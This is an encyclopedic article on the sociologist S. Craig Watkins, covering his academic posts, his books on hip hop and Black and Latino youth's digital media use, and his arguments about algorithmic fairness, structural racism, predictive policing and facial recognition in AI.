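# S. Craig Watkins: career, books, and work on AI and racial equity

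## Who is S. Craig Watkins, and what posts has he held?

S. Craig Watkins is a sociologist at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin). His first books were about hip hop, Black cinema and how young people use digital media. Since about 2018 he has worked mostly on artificial intelligence, particularly how AI systems treat people of different races and how hospitals and clinics might use them safely. He holds the Ernest A. Sharpe Centennial Professorship in the university's college of communication and directs the IC² Institute, one of the university's research institutes. The S stands for Samuel, and some university records list him as Samuel C. Watkins. He is not Craig Watkins, the late district attorney of Dallas County.

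Watkins trained in sociology, not computing, but MIT and Google have sought him out on AI. He has long studied who gains from new technology and who does not, especially among Black and Latino teenagers, and that question bears on AI because of how engineers build it. Instead of writing a machine-learning model's rules by hand, they give a program many past cases with their outcomes, such as loan applications and the bank's decision on each. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers come close to the recorded ones, then applies the same patterns to new applicants. If loan officers used to turn down Black applicants whom they would have accepted had they been white, those refusals count as correct answers in the training data, and the model will tend to repeat them.

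Such records can reflect systemic (or structural) racism as well as individual prejudice. Watkins is particularly concerned with systemic racism, the racial disadvantage that linked institutions such as housing, schools and policing produce, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, if a family cannot buy a house in a district, its children cannot attend the schools there, and housing and school records will show the difference without showing a single prejudiced act. In an article from the MIT Jameel Clinic, which works on AI in health, the political scientist Fotini Christia warns that technologies that rely on historical data can further entrench racial bias, but adds that the same tools can help researchers find unequal outcomes and understand their causes.

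In March 2022, Watkins told MIT News that new AI systems "can replicate historical biases at scale", and he wanted to know how to build models that deal with inequality better (*How artificial intelligence can help combat systemic racism*). He had already discussed the problem with a general audience at TEDxMIT in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Racial Justice* (Watkins, 2021). The writer and podcaster Brené Brown later interviewed him about it in *Why AI's Potential to Combat or Scale Systemic Injustice Still Comes Down to Humans*.

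### Training and early posts

Watkins earned a BA in sociology from UT Austin in 1988 and a PhD in sociology from the University of Michigan in 1994. These dates come from his undated *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to 2012 and gives the fullest account of his early career. The first article it lists, written with Richard Allen and Michael Thornton in 1992, examined African Americans' beliefs about race and how those beliefs relate to social structure.

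He was an assistant professor of sociology at Temple University in Philadelphia from 1993 to 1995, starting before he finished his doctorate. He then returned to Texas, where he has stayed. From 1995 to 1999 he was an assistant professor in sociology and in the university's Center for African and African American Studies, with a courtesy appointment (an affiliation outside a professor's home department) in Radio-Television-Film. Radio-Television-Film became his main department in 1999. He kept his post in African American studies and became an associate professor in 2001. He was still an associate professor when the CV ends, so he became a full professor later.

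His list of talks shows roughly when his interests shifted. In the late 1990s he spoke to sociologists about ghetto films and the "hip hop nation". In 2004 he was on a panel about race in video game design at a conference on race and technology in Santa Barbara, and in 2008 he presented a preliminary assessment of a community computer clinic to an Austin city commission. After 2009 his invitations came mostly from school boards, librarians and teachers. Others included IBM's Center for Social Software and a National Institute on Drug Abuse meeting on digital media in treating teenagers. He also spoke at MIT in 2007 and 2012, well before his visiting post there.

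Watkins held a fellowship at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford, a residential centre where scholars pursue their own research, but sources disagree on the date. His CV gives 2009, while the Encyclopedia.com entry *Watkins, S. Craig* gives 2006–07. The earlier date is probably right, because the entry lists none of his books after 2005 and cites web pages from that October, which suggests it was compiled well before 2009. He may have held two fellowships, though neither document lists two.

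The largest grant on Watkins's CV came through the MacArthur Foundation. It paid for the Connected Learning Research Network, which studied how young people learn when their interests, friends and schooling support one another. The foundation gave the University of California, Irvine, $4.2 million over three years, of which $421,558 went to Watkins's part for 2011 to 2013. He was principal investigator of the Digital Edge, an ethnographic study (one based on long periods of observing people in their own settings) of teenagers' use of digital media in and out of school. The Connected Learning Alliance's *S. Craig Watkins* also lists case studies of teachers who were redesigning their lessons around digital media. PRovoke Media (2020), a public relations trade publication, traces two of his books, *The Digital Edge* and *Don't Knock the Hustle*, to this network.

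### The Institute for Media Innovation

Watkins's first recorded post involving AI came in September 2018, when Jay Bernhardt, dean of UT Austin's Moody College of Communication, named him to lead a new Institute for Media Innovation. Kosinski (2018) reported in the student newspaper article *Moody launches Institute for Media Innovation* that the institute would be a research and practice hub for new media, open to staff and students from across the university. Researchers would study a problem, then develop applications from their findings. Bernhardt also wanted partnerships with regional and national companies.

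Watkins initially suggested that the institute's first study might survey how students at the university used social media. But when it began work, its first projects were about AI. They examined how smartphones and digital assistants fit into daily life, and what companies do with the data they collect on people's conversations, searches and movements. Watkins told the Moody College of Communication in *Building ethical, smart future* that the work would help people to think about AI "more critically, creatively and ethically". The institute was small, and he called it a "boutique hub". Its research team consisted of master's and doctoral students, and he expected to award three small grants to college staff over a summer and autumn, apparently in 2019.

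The institute's later work is hard to establish. A one-line note from the Moody College of Communication describes it as working on the design and deployment of ethical AI, without naming a project. The college's later feature on Watkins, *Innovative, ethical futures*, still introduces him as founding director, but the student projects it describes belong to a different unit, the Texas Immersive Institute. MIT's biography of him from his visit mentions studies of how racial and cultural differences affect the use of AI devices, and chatbots for people with little access to mental health care. It credits these to Watkins as head of the institute and of a research group in Good Systems, the university's programme on ethical AI, without distinguishing between the two. His current profile at the IC² Institute does not mention the Institute for Media Innovation, which may have closed or become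 inactive.

### The visiting professorship at MIT

Watkins spent 2021–22 as a Martin Luther King Jr. Visiting Professor at MIT. He was one of nine people in that year's group, a record for the programme, which was then in its 31st year. The provost, Martin Schmidt, had called for nominations in November 2020. Schmidt (2020) wrote in *MLK Visiting Professor/Scholar Program* that the programme honours King by increasing the presence of minority scholars at MIT, and that it had "never been more important".

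According to MIT's *Nomination Process*, a faculty committee reviews each nomination and the host department makes the offer. A first visiting appointment lasts a semester or a year. The host can nominate the scholar for up to one more year if it submits a plan to share the cost.

MIT's Institute for Data, Systems, and Society, which applies statistics and computing to social problems, hosted Watkins. MIT's *S. Craig Watkins* names Christia and D. Fox Harrell, who works on computing and digital media, as his sponsors there. According to MIT News' *MIT welcomes nine MLK Visiting Professors and Scholars for 2021-22*, Watkins was to help research how large datasets might bring about structural change on systemic racism. He was also to work with MIT's Center for Advanced Virtuality on computer systems that help people take another person's point of view. Once at MIT, he joined the policing and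 housing groups of a new MIT initiative on systemic racism.

### The IC² Institute

Watkins became director of the IC² Institute in Austin on 1 January 2022, halfway through his year at MIT. In March, MIT News still listed the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society as his academic home for the visit, so he held both posts for some months.

Watkins took over the IC² Institute, which George Kozmetsky, then dean of the business school, had founded in 1977 as a "think and do tank" on economic development. It had little to do with race or AI. Its name stands for innovation, creativity and capital (UT Austin, 2017). Kozmetsky had been urging local leaders since 1971 to make Austin a technology city. The institute says it ran the country's first business plan competition in 1984. In 1989 it opened the Austin Technology Incubator, which helps new companies get started, and in 1990 it formed a network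 to provide early funding to young firms.

The IC2 Institute first changed direction before Watkins, under Art Markman, who became director in 2018. Markman told the Austin American-Statesman, in *UT's IC2 Institute taking on new focus, chief says*, that the institute could change its focus after more than forty years of moving university inventions into business. Under him, it studied the economies of communities outside the big Texan cities, and its Home to Texas programme found students well-paid internships and research work in their home towns. Markman left the post after becoming a vice provost of the university.

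Watkins promised to build on those local partnerships. In UT Austin's *S. Craig Watkins Appointed New Director of the IC2 Institute*, he also spoke of using new technologies and data for an innovation economy "predicated on inclusion and social impact". The IC² Institute has since adopted a new mission, "Innovating Well-Being", and under Watkins its work includes a programme on AI in health care. This work is very different from business plan competitions, but the interest in places outside the big cities continues in research on rural clinics.

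He is now executive director of the IC² Institute. The latest dated confirmation is the institute's *Staff Organizational Chart* (2026), dated 1 July, which places him under the university's vice president for research. It lists nine other staff members and shows the post of director of research and innovation as vacant.

### Which department?

Biographies of Watkins give different departments for him, mainly because many of them are old. His CV, the student newspaper in 2018 and MIT's page list him in Radio-Television-Film. But by the time of his MIT visit, UT Austin's own records placed him in journalism. A photograph caption in the announcement of his IC² appointment describes him as journalism faculty, and the university's spring 2022 catalogue lists him as a professor in the School of Journalism and Media. MIT probably reused an older biography. He therefore moved between September 2018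 and the end of 2021. In August 2020, PRovoke Media reported that he was about to take up the Sharpe professorship. The move may have come with that post, but no document connects the two.

UT Austin's *Moody College of Communication Faculty* still listed him in the School of Journalism and Media in spring 2026. It also lists a second honour that is not in the 2022 edition, the George and Ronya Kozmetsky Centennial Lectureship, which bears the name of the IC² Institute's founder.

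UT Austin's expert page for journalists, *Craig Watkins*, also lists him as a professor in the African and African Diaspora Studies Department. The catalogue lists no second department for him, though it does for many of his colleagues. He has had some tie to African American studies at Texas since 1995, so he most likely has an affiliation that the catalogue does not count as an appointment.

### Advisory roles

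Outside the university, Watkins advises companies, charities and professional bodies. The list below comes from his own institute's page, the IC² Institute's *S. Craig Watkins*, which gives no dates or terms for the roles. UT Austin's *S. Craig Watkins, Ph.D.*, a page for a professional course he teaches on the future of work, adds some detail on three of them.

- **Google**, the search and software company. Watkins sits on an advisory group on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content.
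- **Google DeepMind**, the company's AI laboratory, which develops its Gemini models. The profile does not describe what he does for it.
- **Fathom**, a newer organisation that brings together people with differing views on how society should manage the transition to a world with AI.
- **Scratch**, a free programming language with which children build games and animations by joining blocks on a screen.
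- **Pew Research Center**, which surveys public opinion and social trends in the United States. He advised on a project about teenagers, social media and mental health.
- **American Psychological Association**, the main professional body for American psychologists. He contributed to its first health advisory on AI and the well-being of adolescents.

His roles with Scratch, Pew and the psychologists' association follow from his years of research on teenagers and media. The two Google roles raise a possible conflict of interest, because he also studies how young people use digital assistants, which Google sells. There is no public evidence that the company has shaped his conclusions, but neither page has information on whether it pays him.

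## What did his books argue about Black youth, hip hop and digital media?

Watkins published six books between 1998 and 2019, all about young people and the media they use. The first two cover hip hop, the culture of rapping, DJing, break dancing and graffiti that began in New York in the 1970s. The other four cover the internet, mobile phones and the careers that young people try to build with them. Watkins saw hip hop and digital media as one subject. In *Is Facebook a Gated Community?*, he told the media scholar Henry Jenkins (2009) that hip hop was "participatory and performative", like the online culture that followed, and that its artists had used technology inventively from the beginning.

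### Why Hollywood wanted Black films

*Representing: Hip Hop Culture and the Production of Black Cinema* (1998) starts from a contradiction. In the 1980s and 1990s, American governments were fighting a war on drugs, building prisons and tightening welfare rules, and young Black people suffered much of the harm. At the same time, companies found they could sell Black youth culture to almost anyone. Watkins asked why the film industry suddenly took an interest in Black cinema after neglecting it for decades.

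His answer is largely about business. The publisher's synopsis, which the bookseller Powell's reproduces, lists five causes: changes in the film industry, a revival of independent filmmaking, the cross-marketing of music, video and film, a growing market for hip hop, and public struggles over how to depict Black people. With cross-marketing, a rap song and its video could advertise a film while the film helped sell the song, so a studio could reach hip hop's existing audience.

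Two of the seven chapters are about the director Spike Lee, whose *Do the Right Thing* (1989) made heavy use of Public Enemy's song "Fight the Power". Watkins treats Lee as an entrepreneur as well as an artist. Kun (2002), in *Two Turntables and a Social Movement*, reports Watkins's view that Lee turned his position at the edge of the industry "into a source of opportunity". Two more chapters cover the "hood" films, violent dramas about young men in poor Black districts, such as *Boyz N the Hood* (1991) and *Menace II Society* (1993). The first starred Ice Cube, a former member of the rap group N.W.A. Watkins explains the run of similar films as the industry's response to the popularity of gangsta rap and to a wider public fascination with the ghetto.

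Other critics were harsher about these films. Nelson George wrote that they had "largely failed the culture", and Gary Dauphin complained that many had no tie to hip hop except "at the point of sale". Kun notes that Watkins neither praised nor condemned them. His approach helps explain why studios kept repeating the formula, but it leaves open whether the films did any good for the teenagers they depicted.

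Nikitah Imani (1999) made the sharpest attack on *Representing*, in a review for *Contemporary Sociology*. Imani called the book "an imposter", arguing that hip hop had nothing to do with its substance, and wondered whether the publisher had put the words in the subtitle to sell copies. The table of contents lends this some support, since the epilogue's title mentions hip hop but none of the seven chapter titles do.

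Kun partly agrees. If hip hop means music, dance and graffiti, he writes, *Representing* "isn't quite a hip-hop book". Watkins even passes over films directly about hip hop, such as *Beat Street* and *Krush Groove*. But Watkins defined hip hop as "a generational discourse", meaning roughly the shared outlook of young Black people who grew up with factory closures and cuts to public services, and by that definition Kun found the book exhaustive. Imani's complaint still has some merit, since a definition this broad would include almost any film about young Black people in those years. Archon Fung, in a *Boston Book Review* piece quoted on the University of Chicago Press's page for *Representing*, also praised the economic analysis, finding Watkins "at his most sophisticated and persuasive" when explaining the success of entrepreneurial Black artists.

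### Who controls hip hop?

Watkins wrote *Hip Hop Matters* (2005) for a general audience. Its first half is about the music business and its second about politics. In both, he follows the fights to control hip hop, because he thought their outcome would affect the young people who live by it. According to Beacon Press's page for the book, he also criticised the corporate takeover of the music and the misogyny that undermined its progressive claims.

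*Hip Hop Matters* recounts the making of "The Message", often described as the first rap song with a social conscience. According to the blogger Chase March's summary of the book, a studio percussionist, Duke Bootee, came up with the rhythm and later the chorus. Grandmaster Flash and the Furious Five, who usually made party records, found the song preachy and did not want it. Sylvia Robinson, who owned their label, went ahead with one member of the group, Melle Mel, and released the record under the whole group's name.

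The book's account of SoundScan, a system for counting record sales, shows how technology changed hip hop's economy. Before 1991, *Billboard* magazine's staff compiled its popularity charts by telephoning shops to ask what was selling. According to March, Watkins explains that some shop owners underreported rap sales because they disliked rap or worried about what it meant for their business. SoundScan instead took the figures from barcode scanners at the till. Within weeks of the change, on 22 June 1991, an N.W.A. album was at number one, ahead of the rock group R.E.M. (The New Republic, 1991). The ranking gave N.W.A. commercial legitimacy, which helped the group sell more records.

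On this account, rap was already popular and better counting revealed it. The Ringer (2021) takes much the same view. But The New Republic gave a different explanation in 1991: the old system had relied on shops in big cities, while the scanners were in chain stores, many of them in white suburban malls. The new charts therefore counted sales more honestly, but also counted different buyers.

Later research by Vincent Carter of Emory University, summarised by The Society Pages, complicates the view that SoundScan made the count fairer. In SoundScan's early years, many shops with mostly Black customers had no scanners, so their sales counted for less. Carter compared chart positions with the gold and platinum awards that mark a record's total sales. Before SoundScan, number-one songs that stayed longer on the R&B and hip hop chart were more likely to win an award. Afterwards, those that stayed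 on it for a shorter time were more likely to win one, although a long stay on the general pop chart still helped. Carter concluded that Black audiences had lost influence over which artists succeeded, which could happen even as rap rose in the charts. This finding fits Watkins's larger question about control.

He was ambivalent about the internet too. In 1999 Public Enemy released an album online and kept ownership of the master recordings, which record companies usually own. In 2002 the group invited fans to remix its songs for another album. Watkins devoted a chapter to the web, which he described to Jenkins as hip hop's "new town square", where fans could discuss social issues that corporate radio left out. But he also wrote, in a passage March quotes, that the internet had soon become "a tool for consumption, leisure, and entertainment".

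The political chapters of *Hip Hop Matters* examine whether hip hop could achieve anything outside music. The Austin Chronicle's review highlights Kwame Kilpatrick, then mayor of Detroit; the activists who failed to defeat Proposition 21, a California measure on youth crime; and the Spelman College students who protested against misogyny in rap. Watkins expected that politicians would have to take hip hop's young Black and Latino audience into account. The reviewer doubted this, citing the rapper Sean Combs's failure to turn out young voters.

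Reviewers mostly liked *Hip Hop Matters*. Greg Tate, in his review *The Color of Money* for The Nation, called it the best study yet of the hip hop industry, but complained that Watkins and two other writers on hip hop had ignored the Iraq war and the Patriot Act. Publishers Weekly called it "solid" in 2005 but found no overt thesis, and thought Watkins plainly preferred rap with a political message.

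The political scientist Lester Spence thought the book was "probably the best book of its kind", but objected that Watkins contrasts "corporate rap" with other rap without saying what separates them. Spence recalled that N.W.A.'s *Straight Outta Compton* was not a corporate release, while *Be*, by the socially conscious rapper Common, was about as corporate as a record could be. "The Message" raises the same difficulty, because it was the label that pushed for a serious song.

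Spence also objected to the word "movement". He separated politics, in which groups compete for the resources of the state, from cultural politics, such as the fight over SoundScan. Kilpatrick may have been a hip hop mayor in style, but Spence thought his policies owed more to the centrist wing of the Democratic Party. Spence asked whether campaigns led by rappers change what young people want from government. Watkins shows that hip hop could bring people to a rally or a polling station, which is a smaller claim than the book's subtitle, *Politics, Pop Culture, and the Struggle for the Soul of a Movement*, suggests.

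### MySpace, Facebook and race

Watkins gathered his own data for *The Young and the Digital* (2009). In a 2011 piece for the University of Texas at Austin, he wrote that he had assembled a research team seven years earlier, when few people besides enthusiasts used social media. Beacon Press's page for the book lists over 500 surveys and 350 long interviews. The team questioned young people, parents and teachers. Watkins also spent time in classrooms, and for about six months he followed four college students who played video games together. Every two weeks he emailed them questions to answer in a diary, then discussed the answers with each of them.

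His main finding was that young people go online to be with people they already know. This contradicted a common reading of *Bowling Alone*, in which the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that television had kept Americans at home and weakened their ties to neighbours. Watkins told Jenkins that teenagers rarely thought of time at a computer or on a phone as time alone. His four gamers hardly ever played by themselves. He even wondered whether constant contact was making young people "too social".

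He also drew on research from 1995, when Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave 48 Pittsburgh families a computer and an internet connection. In the first four weeks, teenage boys spent about eight hours a week online and teenage girls about six, while adults spent an hour or less. In the chapter that Beacon Press reprints, Watkins argued that the teenagers were online more because they had found a way to reach their school friends.

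In a chapter called "Digital Gates", Watkins argued that when people take their friendships online, they take the segregation of those friendships with them. The chapter is about MySpace and Facebook, the two largest social networks of the time. MySpace had been more popular with students, but between 2004 and 2007 white college students left it for Facebook. *Digital Gates* (2014), a summary of the chapter on a university course blog, reports that in a 2007 survey 84% of white students preferred Facebook, compared with 66% of Latino students. Students with better-educated parents were also more likely to use Facebook.

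Most Latino students preferred Facebook too, and the gap of 18 percentage points does not by itself show why the groups differed. Facebook had started as a site for colleges, and students may have gone where their classmates were. The language they used is better evidence that race mattered. Daniels (2011), in *Race, Racism & Social Networking Sites*, writes that Watkins's participants, who were aged 15 to 24, called MySpace "uneducated", "trashy" and "ghetto", and Facebook "selective", "clean" and "trustworthy". Watkins noticed that people who live in gated communities describe their neighbourhoods in similar words. He borrowed the anthropologists' term "gating" for the habit of building physical or social walls to keep others out. He told Jenkins that the websites themselves "do not cause racial divisions".

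Others found the same split. The researcher danah boyd interviewed 103 teenagers and watched young people online for 2,000 hours across 17 states. The Week's *Facebook's 'white flight'* cites her work alongside a 2008 Pew survey, in which Facebook users were more likely to be college graduates and MySpace users more likely to be Black or Hispanic women without a degree. In the Connected Learning Alliance's *The Rhetoric of MySpace vs. Facebook* (2009), boyd quotes an interviewee who described MySpace as "like ghetto". Because separate interviews and a survey agree with Watkins's result, it is unlikely to be a quirk of his sample.

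He also claims that young people look online for others like themselves, and that race is the most notable similarity. This claim is less certain. Daniels cites a 2010 study in which Wimmer and Lewis found that region, ethnicity and attending an elite institution also affect whom people befriend on Facebook.

Melanie Kohnen (2011), in a review of *The Young and the Digital*, found its argument against claims of social isolation convincing, but thought Watkins undervalued friendships that exist only online. He treated the bonds between *World of Warcraft* players as fleeting, and wrote that most young people wanted to be online with "friends rather than strangers". Kohnen pointed out that fan communities often consist of people who never meet but can still form close, lasting friendships. Watkins may have met few such people, since he concentrated on sites where people add friends from school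 and college. Jenkins, who put the book on the syllabus of his graduate course, also said he did not agree with all of it.

### The participation gap

In February 2010 Watkins gave the opening keynote, "How Black and Latino Youth Are Remaking the Participation Gap", at the first Digital Media and Learning Conference, in La Jolla, California. The participation gap is the difference in what people can do and learn with digital technology once they have access to it. Watkins said Black and Latino teenagers were themselves changing how people use technology and who can access it.

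He tested that idea in *The Digital Edge* (2018), which he wrote with Alexander Cho, Andres Lombana-Bermudez, Vivian Shaw, Jacqueline Ryan Vickery and Lauren Weinzimmer. They observed and interviewed students at a large, racially diverse high school in Austin, which they call Freeway High School. Martin's (2021) review describes a year-long ethnography, while the University of Michigan's Rackham Graduate School calls it a two-year study, perhaps counting time spent on analysis. Neither gives the number of students.

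The "edge" in the title means both that these teenagers were on the margins of wealth, good schooling and the technology industry, and that they were among the first to do new things with technology. Black and Latino teenagers took up the mobile internet early and used it more than their white peers did, so a survey of internet access alone would not have shown their disadvantages.

McClain (2020), in *Angles of the Youth Digital Divide*, sets out the authors' reasoning about how a student can have internet access and still be at a disadvantage. A teenager whose only internet access at home is a phone can watch videos and post pictures, but the phone does less than a computer with broadband, and her data plan may run out. She can use broadband at school and the public library only during their opening hours, which leaves little time to experiment. School rules may also block the websites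 or devices she needs. Even if she gets to a good computer, she still needs someone to teach her how to make something with it. Each of these limits means she learns less than a student with a computer at home and a well-taught class, and over time she is more likely to consume media than to produce it.

Freeway's game design class shows the last step most clearly. The school had equipped the class with 25 iMacs and other devices, but there was no curriculum, assignments or trained teacher. Watkins called it "technology-rich" and "curriculum-poor". Many students lost interest and browsed the web alone. Some did well once they joined a small group project with the university researchers, which suggests that the class had lacked teaching. But Martin asks what those students would have learned without the researchers, and few schools can call on a university team.

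Outside lessons, the students were resourceful. They lent one another devices and used proxy servers to get round the school's blocks. Watkins told the Rackham Graduate School that one student used an online tutorial to build a gaming computer with his friends. After-school programmes also let students follow their own interests and gain standing with teachers and classmates. None of this made up for what the school failed to provide. Freeway concentrated on getting students to graduate, and many finished without knowing how to prepare for college. Watkins wanted schools to teach advanced problem-solving and how to draw meaning from data, and to ask whether they were preparing students for tasks in which people keep an advantage over "intelligent machines".

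McClain admired the book but thought it unfair to teachers. Watkins asks why schools put buying technology ahead of a good curriculum, but teachers often have little control over what they teach, and in weaker schools test results can decide both funding and jobs. A school under that pressure may be unable to follow his advice, even if it is good. This objection affects his remedy more than his evidence that the game design class lacked teaching. The study covered one school in Austin, so it cannot show how common such classes are.

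### Careers in an uncertain economy

*Don't Knock the Hustle* (2019) grew out of Watkins's dissatisfaction with how schools like Freeway prepared students for work. He interviewed people in their twenties about how they make opportunities for themselves when steady careers are harder to count on. They were using technology to start projects in entertainment, education and civic life, often as "side hustles" alongside or outside a regular job.

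His example for the Rackham Graduate School was a group of independent game developers who met once a month to talk about their projects, shared contacts and knowledge, and made their own mobile and computer games. Watkins saw such groups as informal laboratories at the edge of an industry that large companies dominate, and as "a peek into the future" of learning and work.

The example illustrates his point about networks well, but most of these developers had already worked in the games industry. They had skills and contacts that a Freeway student with only a phone would lack, so their success is weak evidence that such a student could do the same. It also doesn't show how many side hustles ever pay a living wage.

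Watkins also co-wrote *Young People's Transition into Creative Work* (2019), on the challenges and opportunities that young people meet as they enter creative jobs.

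## What did he argue at MIT and after about fairness, racism and AI?

When Watkins arrived at MIT, many AI developers already accepted that their systems could treat racial groups unequally and were trying to fix this, but he thought they had misunderstood the problem. He argued this at an MIT seminar in November 2021, in his TEDxMIT talk that December, and in his 2024 interview with Brené Brown on her podcast, Unlocking Us.

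Developers usually rely on algorithmic fairness, the attempt to define equal treatment of groups in measurable terms and make a computer model meet that definition. In *Designing AI for Racial Equity*, the abstract for his seminar, Watkins (2021) called fairness and non-discrimination the most prominent principle in ethical AI but said it remained difficult to put into practice. He wanted designers to go beyond fairness and build systems intended to eliminate the effects of structural racism.

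In his TEDxMIT talk, Watkins distinguished three kinds of racism. Interpersonal racism happens between individuals, as when someone shouts a slur. Institutional racism lies in an organisation's rules and habits, and structural racism lies in the links between organisations. Brown thought Watkins's map of those links looked like the London Underground. Biometric Update's *Taking bias out of AI is starting to look like a job* mentions links between health care and credit, and between schooling and criminal justice. Watkins told Brown that fairness methods treat discrimination as interpersonal, so he expects them to be "largely ineffective" in the long run.

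For example, suppose a bank's model treats applicants with the same income and savings alike. An applicant whose family could not buy a house near good schools will probably have less income and savings, so the model will be more likely to reject her. This happens even though the model passes a test of equal treatment and nobody at the bank has acted on prejudice.

This supports Watkins's claim that a model adjusted for fairness can still reproduce inequality. But group fairness, a stricter definition, requires equal approval rates for each race, whatever the applicants' finances. It would detect this gap, though it would not change the schools. The weaker test is still useful if it stops the bank from adding its own discrimination.

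### Can a model ignore race?

Developers who want a fair model can make it race-unaware by removing race, and anything that obviously indicates it, from the data. Or they can make it race-aware by deliberately taking race into account, for instance because the same measurement means different things for different groups. Watkins doubts that race-unaware models are possible or desirable, but he did not give Brown a worked-out design for a race-aware one.

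Watkins described a large online hiring company that had never asked applicants their race. Its chief executive had realised that racial bias affected the hiring process, but the company could not compare who got interviews by race. Watkins discussed inferring race from résumés, which made the company uncomfortable, and it recognised that it would eventually have to ask applicants. This is a good argument for collecting data on race but a weaker one for race-aware models, because a company can use the data to check its results without feeding it to the model.

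His main evidence that models can detect race when it isn't in their input data is a medical imaging study by Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), published in The Lancet Digital Health five months after his TEDxMIT talk. They trained machine-learning models to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans alone. Olsen's news report on the research, *Study*, says the models succeeded with X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Differences in anatomy or disease rates did not explain the result. One model still worked on X-rays filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

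Watkins concluded that models predicting who will reoffend, repay a loan or finish college in four years were probably detecting race too, and that a race-neutral model might be "virtually impossible". The study does not show this, because its models were trained to find race. A model trained to find pneumonia would learn to use race only if that helped it match the recorded diagnoses, so it may be able to detect race without ever using it.

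The researchers were more careful: Judy Gichoya told Emory University (2022) that the danger comes "if an AI model starts to rely on" this ability, and her co-author Leo Anthony Celi said in MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images* that it was "possible" that medical algorithms were using hidden information about race. A direct test would be to change the racial signal in a scan without changing the disease, then check whether the diagnosis changed. This is difficult at present because, according to Gichoya, nobody knows what the signal is.

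The study shows that data may still reveal race after the race label is removed, so a developer has to test whether a model is race-unaware. Loan files would need their own test, though an address can reveal a lot about race in a segregated city.

### Predicting crime or predicting arrests

Watkins told Brown that a model meant to predict who will commit another crime may instead predict who will be arrested. In a hypothetical example, two districts each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom commit an offence in a given year. Police patrol the second district more, so they arrest 40 offenders there and 20 in the first. A model trained on those arrests would rate the second district as twice as risky (4% versus 2%), although the true rate of offending is 10% in both.

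Suppose the police now move patrols to the second district, and so detect 15% of offenders in the first and 45% in the second. The next year they make 15 and 45 arrests, and the updated model rates the second district three times as risky as the first. Watkins calls this cycle a "self-fulfilling prophecy". A fairness test that compared predictions with arrest records could miss it, because the model would predict arrests equally accurately in both districts.

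The offending rates in this example are made up. Nobody knows the true rates in a real city, so a gap in arrests there could come from heavier policing, more crime or both. The example shows how arrest data can mislead, but not by how much in any particular city.

In 2022, Watkins told Data Nation, a podcast from MIT's Institute for Data, Systems, and Society, that crime prediction could be useful if officials used it to change the conditions that lead to crime. He objected to purely punitive responses such as more aggressive policing and stop and frisk. When the host asked whether technology could be a net benefit in policing, Watkins asked "net benefit for whom", since the people whom police watch most may see no benefit. He hoped that within about five years every police department would consult the community before adopting new technology.

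### The wrongful arrests

In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing almost $4,000 worth of watches from a shop he had never entered. A facial recognition program had matched his old driving licence photo to blurry security footage. According to Data Nation, the police arrested him on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two daughters. The police held him overnight.

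Watkins discussed two such arrests of Black men in his TEDxMIT talk. He told Brown that when police showed one of the men the photograph, the man said it obviously wasn't him, and the police answered that the computer must have got it wrong. Watkins blamed the people who had acted on the match, since they could have compared the man with the photograph themselves. He saw this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or the evidence.

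The program was also at fault. Watkins said facial recognition is less accurate for women and people with darker skin because of the photographs used to train it. Better training data would reduce false matches, but officers would still have to check the rest, and they might check less carefully if they trusted the program more.

Brandon del Pozo, a former police chief of Burlington, Vermont, agreed on the same podcast that a match alone should never justify an arrest. But he warned that if cities ban facial recognition, police hunting a dangerous suspect will go back to stopping anyone who fits the description, which affects more innocent people. He suggested that police might keep using it for serious crimes. This is a reasonable argument against a total ban, but Watkins did not propose one in either interview. It is also compatible with his main demand, that officers check the match before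 they act.

### Aligned with whose values?

Watkins told Brown that he did not fully agree with how people define the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend and value. His first example was a model that Amazon built to help it hire engineers. Amazon abandoned the model after finding that it was biased against women, partly because it had picked up on wording more common in men's résumés. Watkins said the model was "aligned quite neatly" with how Amazon had hired in the past, though many people would call it misaligned.

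He made the same point about COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS in 2016. Narayanan (2022), in *The Limits of the Quantitative Approach to Discrimination*, notes that such tools inform decisions about bail and parole. Watkins said that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and that this resembled how judges had long decided who was likely to reoffend. This comparison is looser than the one with Amazon, because he cited no study that compared the scores with judges' earlier decisions.

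Alignment researchers would probably reply that a badly chosen objective is already a form of misalignment. Amazon wanted good engineers but trained its model to find people who resembled past recruits, and the model did that well. Researchers often call such a mismatch between the training objective and what the designers want a failure of outer alignment.

The disagreement over Amazon is mostly about words. Watkins compared the model with the company's past behaviour, while an alignment researcher would compare it with the company's goals. Both would say the model should not be used, and Amazon evidently agreed.

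The remaining dispute is about whose goals count. When Watkins spoke of "our values as a democratic society", Brown asked who "we" were, and whether the people defining alignment were qualified to do so. Watkins answered that they often lacked the training, and that powerful people might not even be able to imagine what alignment with other communities' values would look like. Predictive policing is a better example of this than Amazon. Residents under surveillance could object to a system even if it did exactly what the police department wanted, so matching the department's intentions more closely would not help them.

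Watkins does not think developers usually intend the harm. He told Brown he knew of no evidence that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Facebook had deliberately designed systems to produce racial disparities. At the hiring company, the founders had never asked how bias might affect their platform. Watkins said the damage could be just as serious without intent. But intent matters more once a company knows about the problem, because it is then choosing to leave the system unchanged.

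### What he would do about it

Watkins told Brown that he had not "landed on a solution" and was not sure that any computational model could handle the links between housing, schooling, health and work. He thought researchers might not yet know which questions to ask or which data to collect, so at MIT he and his colleagues began with single areas such as housing and health care. He told MIT News that "we won't get there with computation alone", though Biometric Update later took him to be arguing that only AI could make AI fair.

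Most of his remedies concern who takes part in building AI. He wants social scientists, ethicists, designers and people who know the relevant field to work alongside engineers. He also wants the people a system will affect to help design it, which he calls building AI "with rather than for people". His project on youth suicide proposed an advisory board of behavioural health specialists and community members for this purpose. He told Brown that the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, two of the main American funders of research, were starting to ask applicants whom they had consulted outside their laboratories.

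This advice is sensible, especially where engineers do not know how their data came about. The founders of the hiring company might have asked about bias if their team had included someone who studied hiring. But Watkins gave Brown no comparison showing that broader teams build fairer models, and an advisory board has little power if it cannot stop a project. Communities also disagree among themselves about policing.

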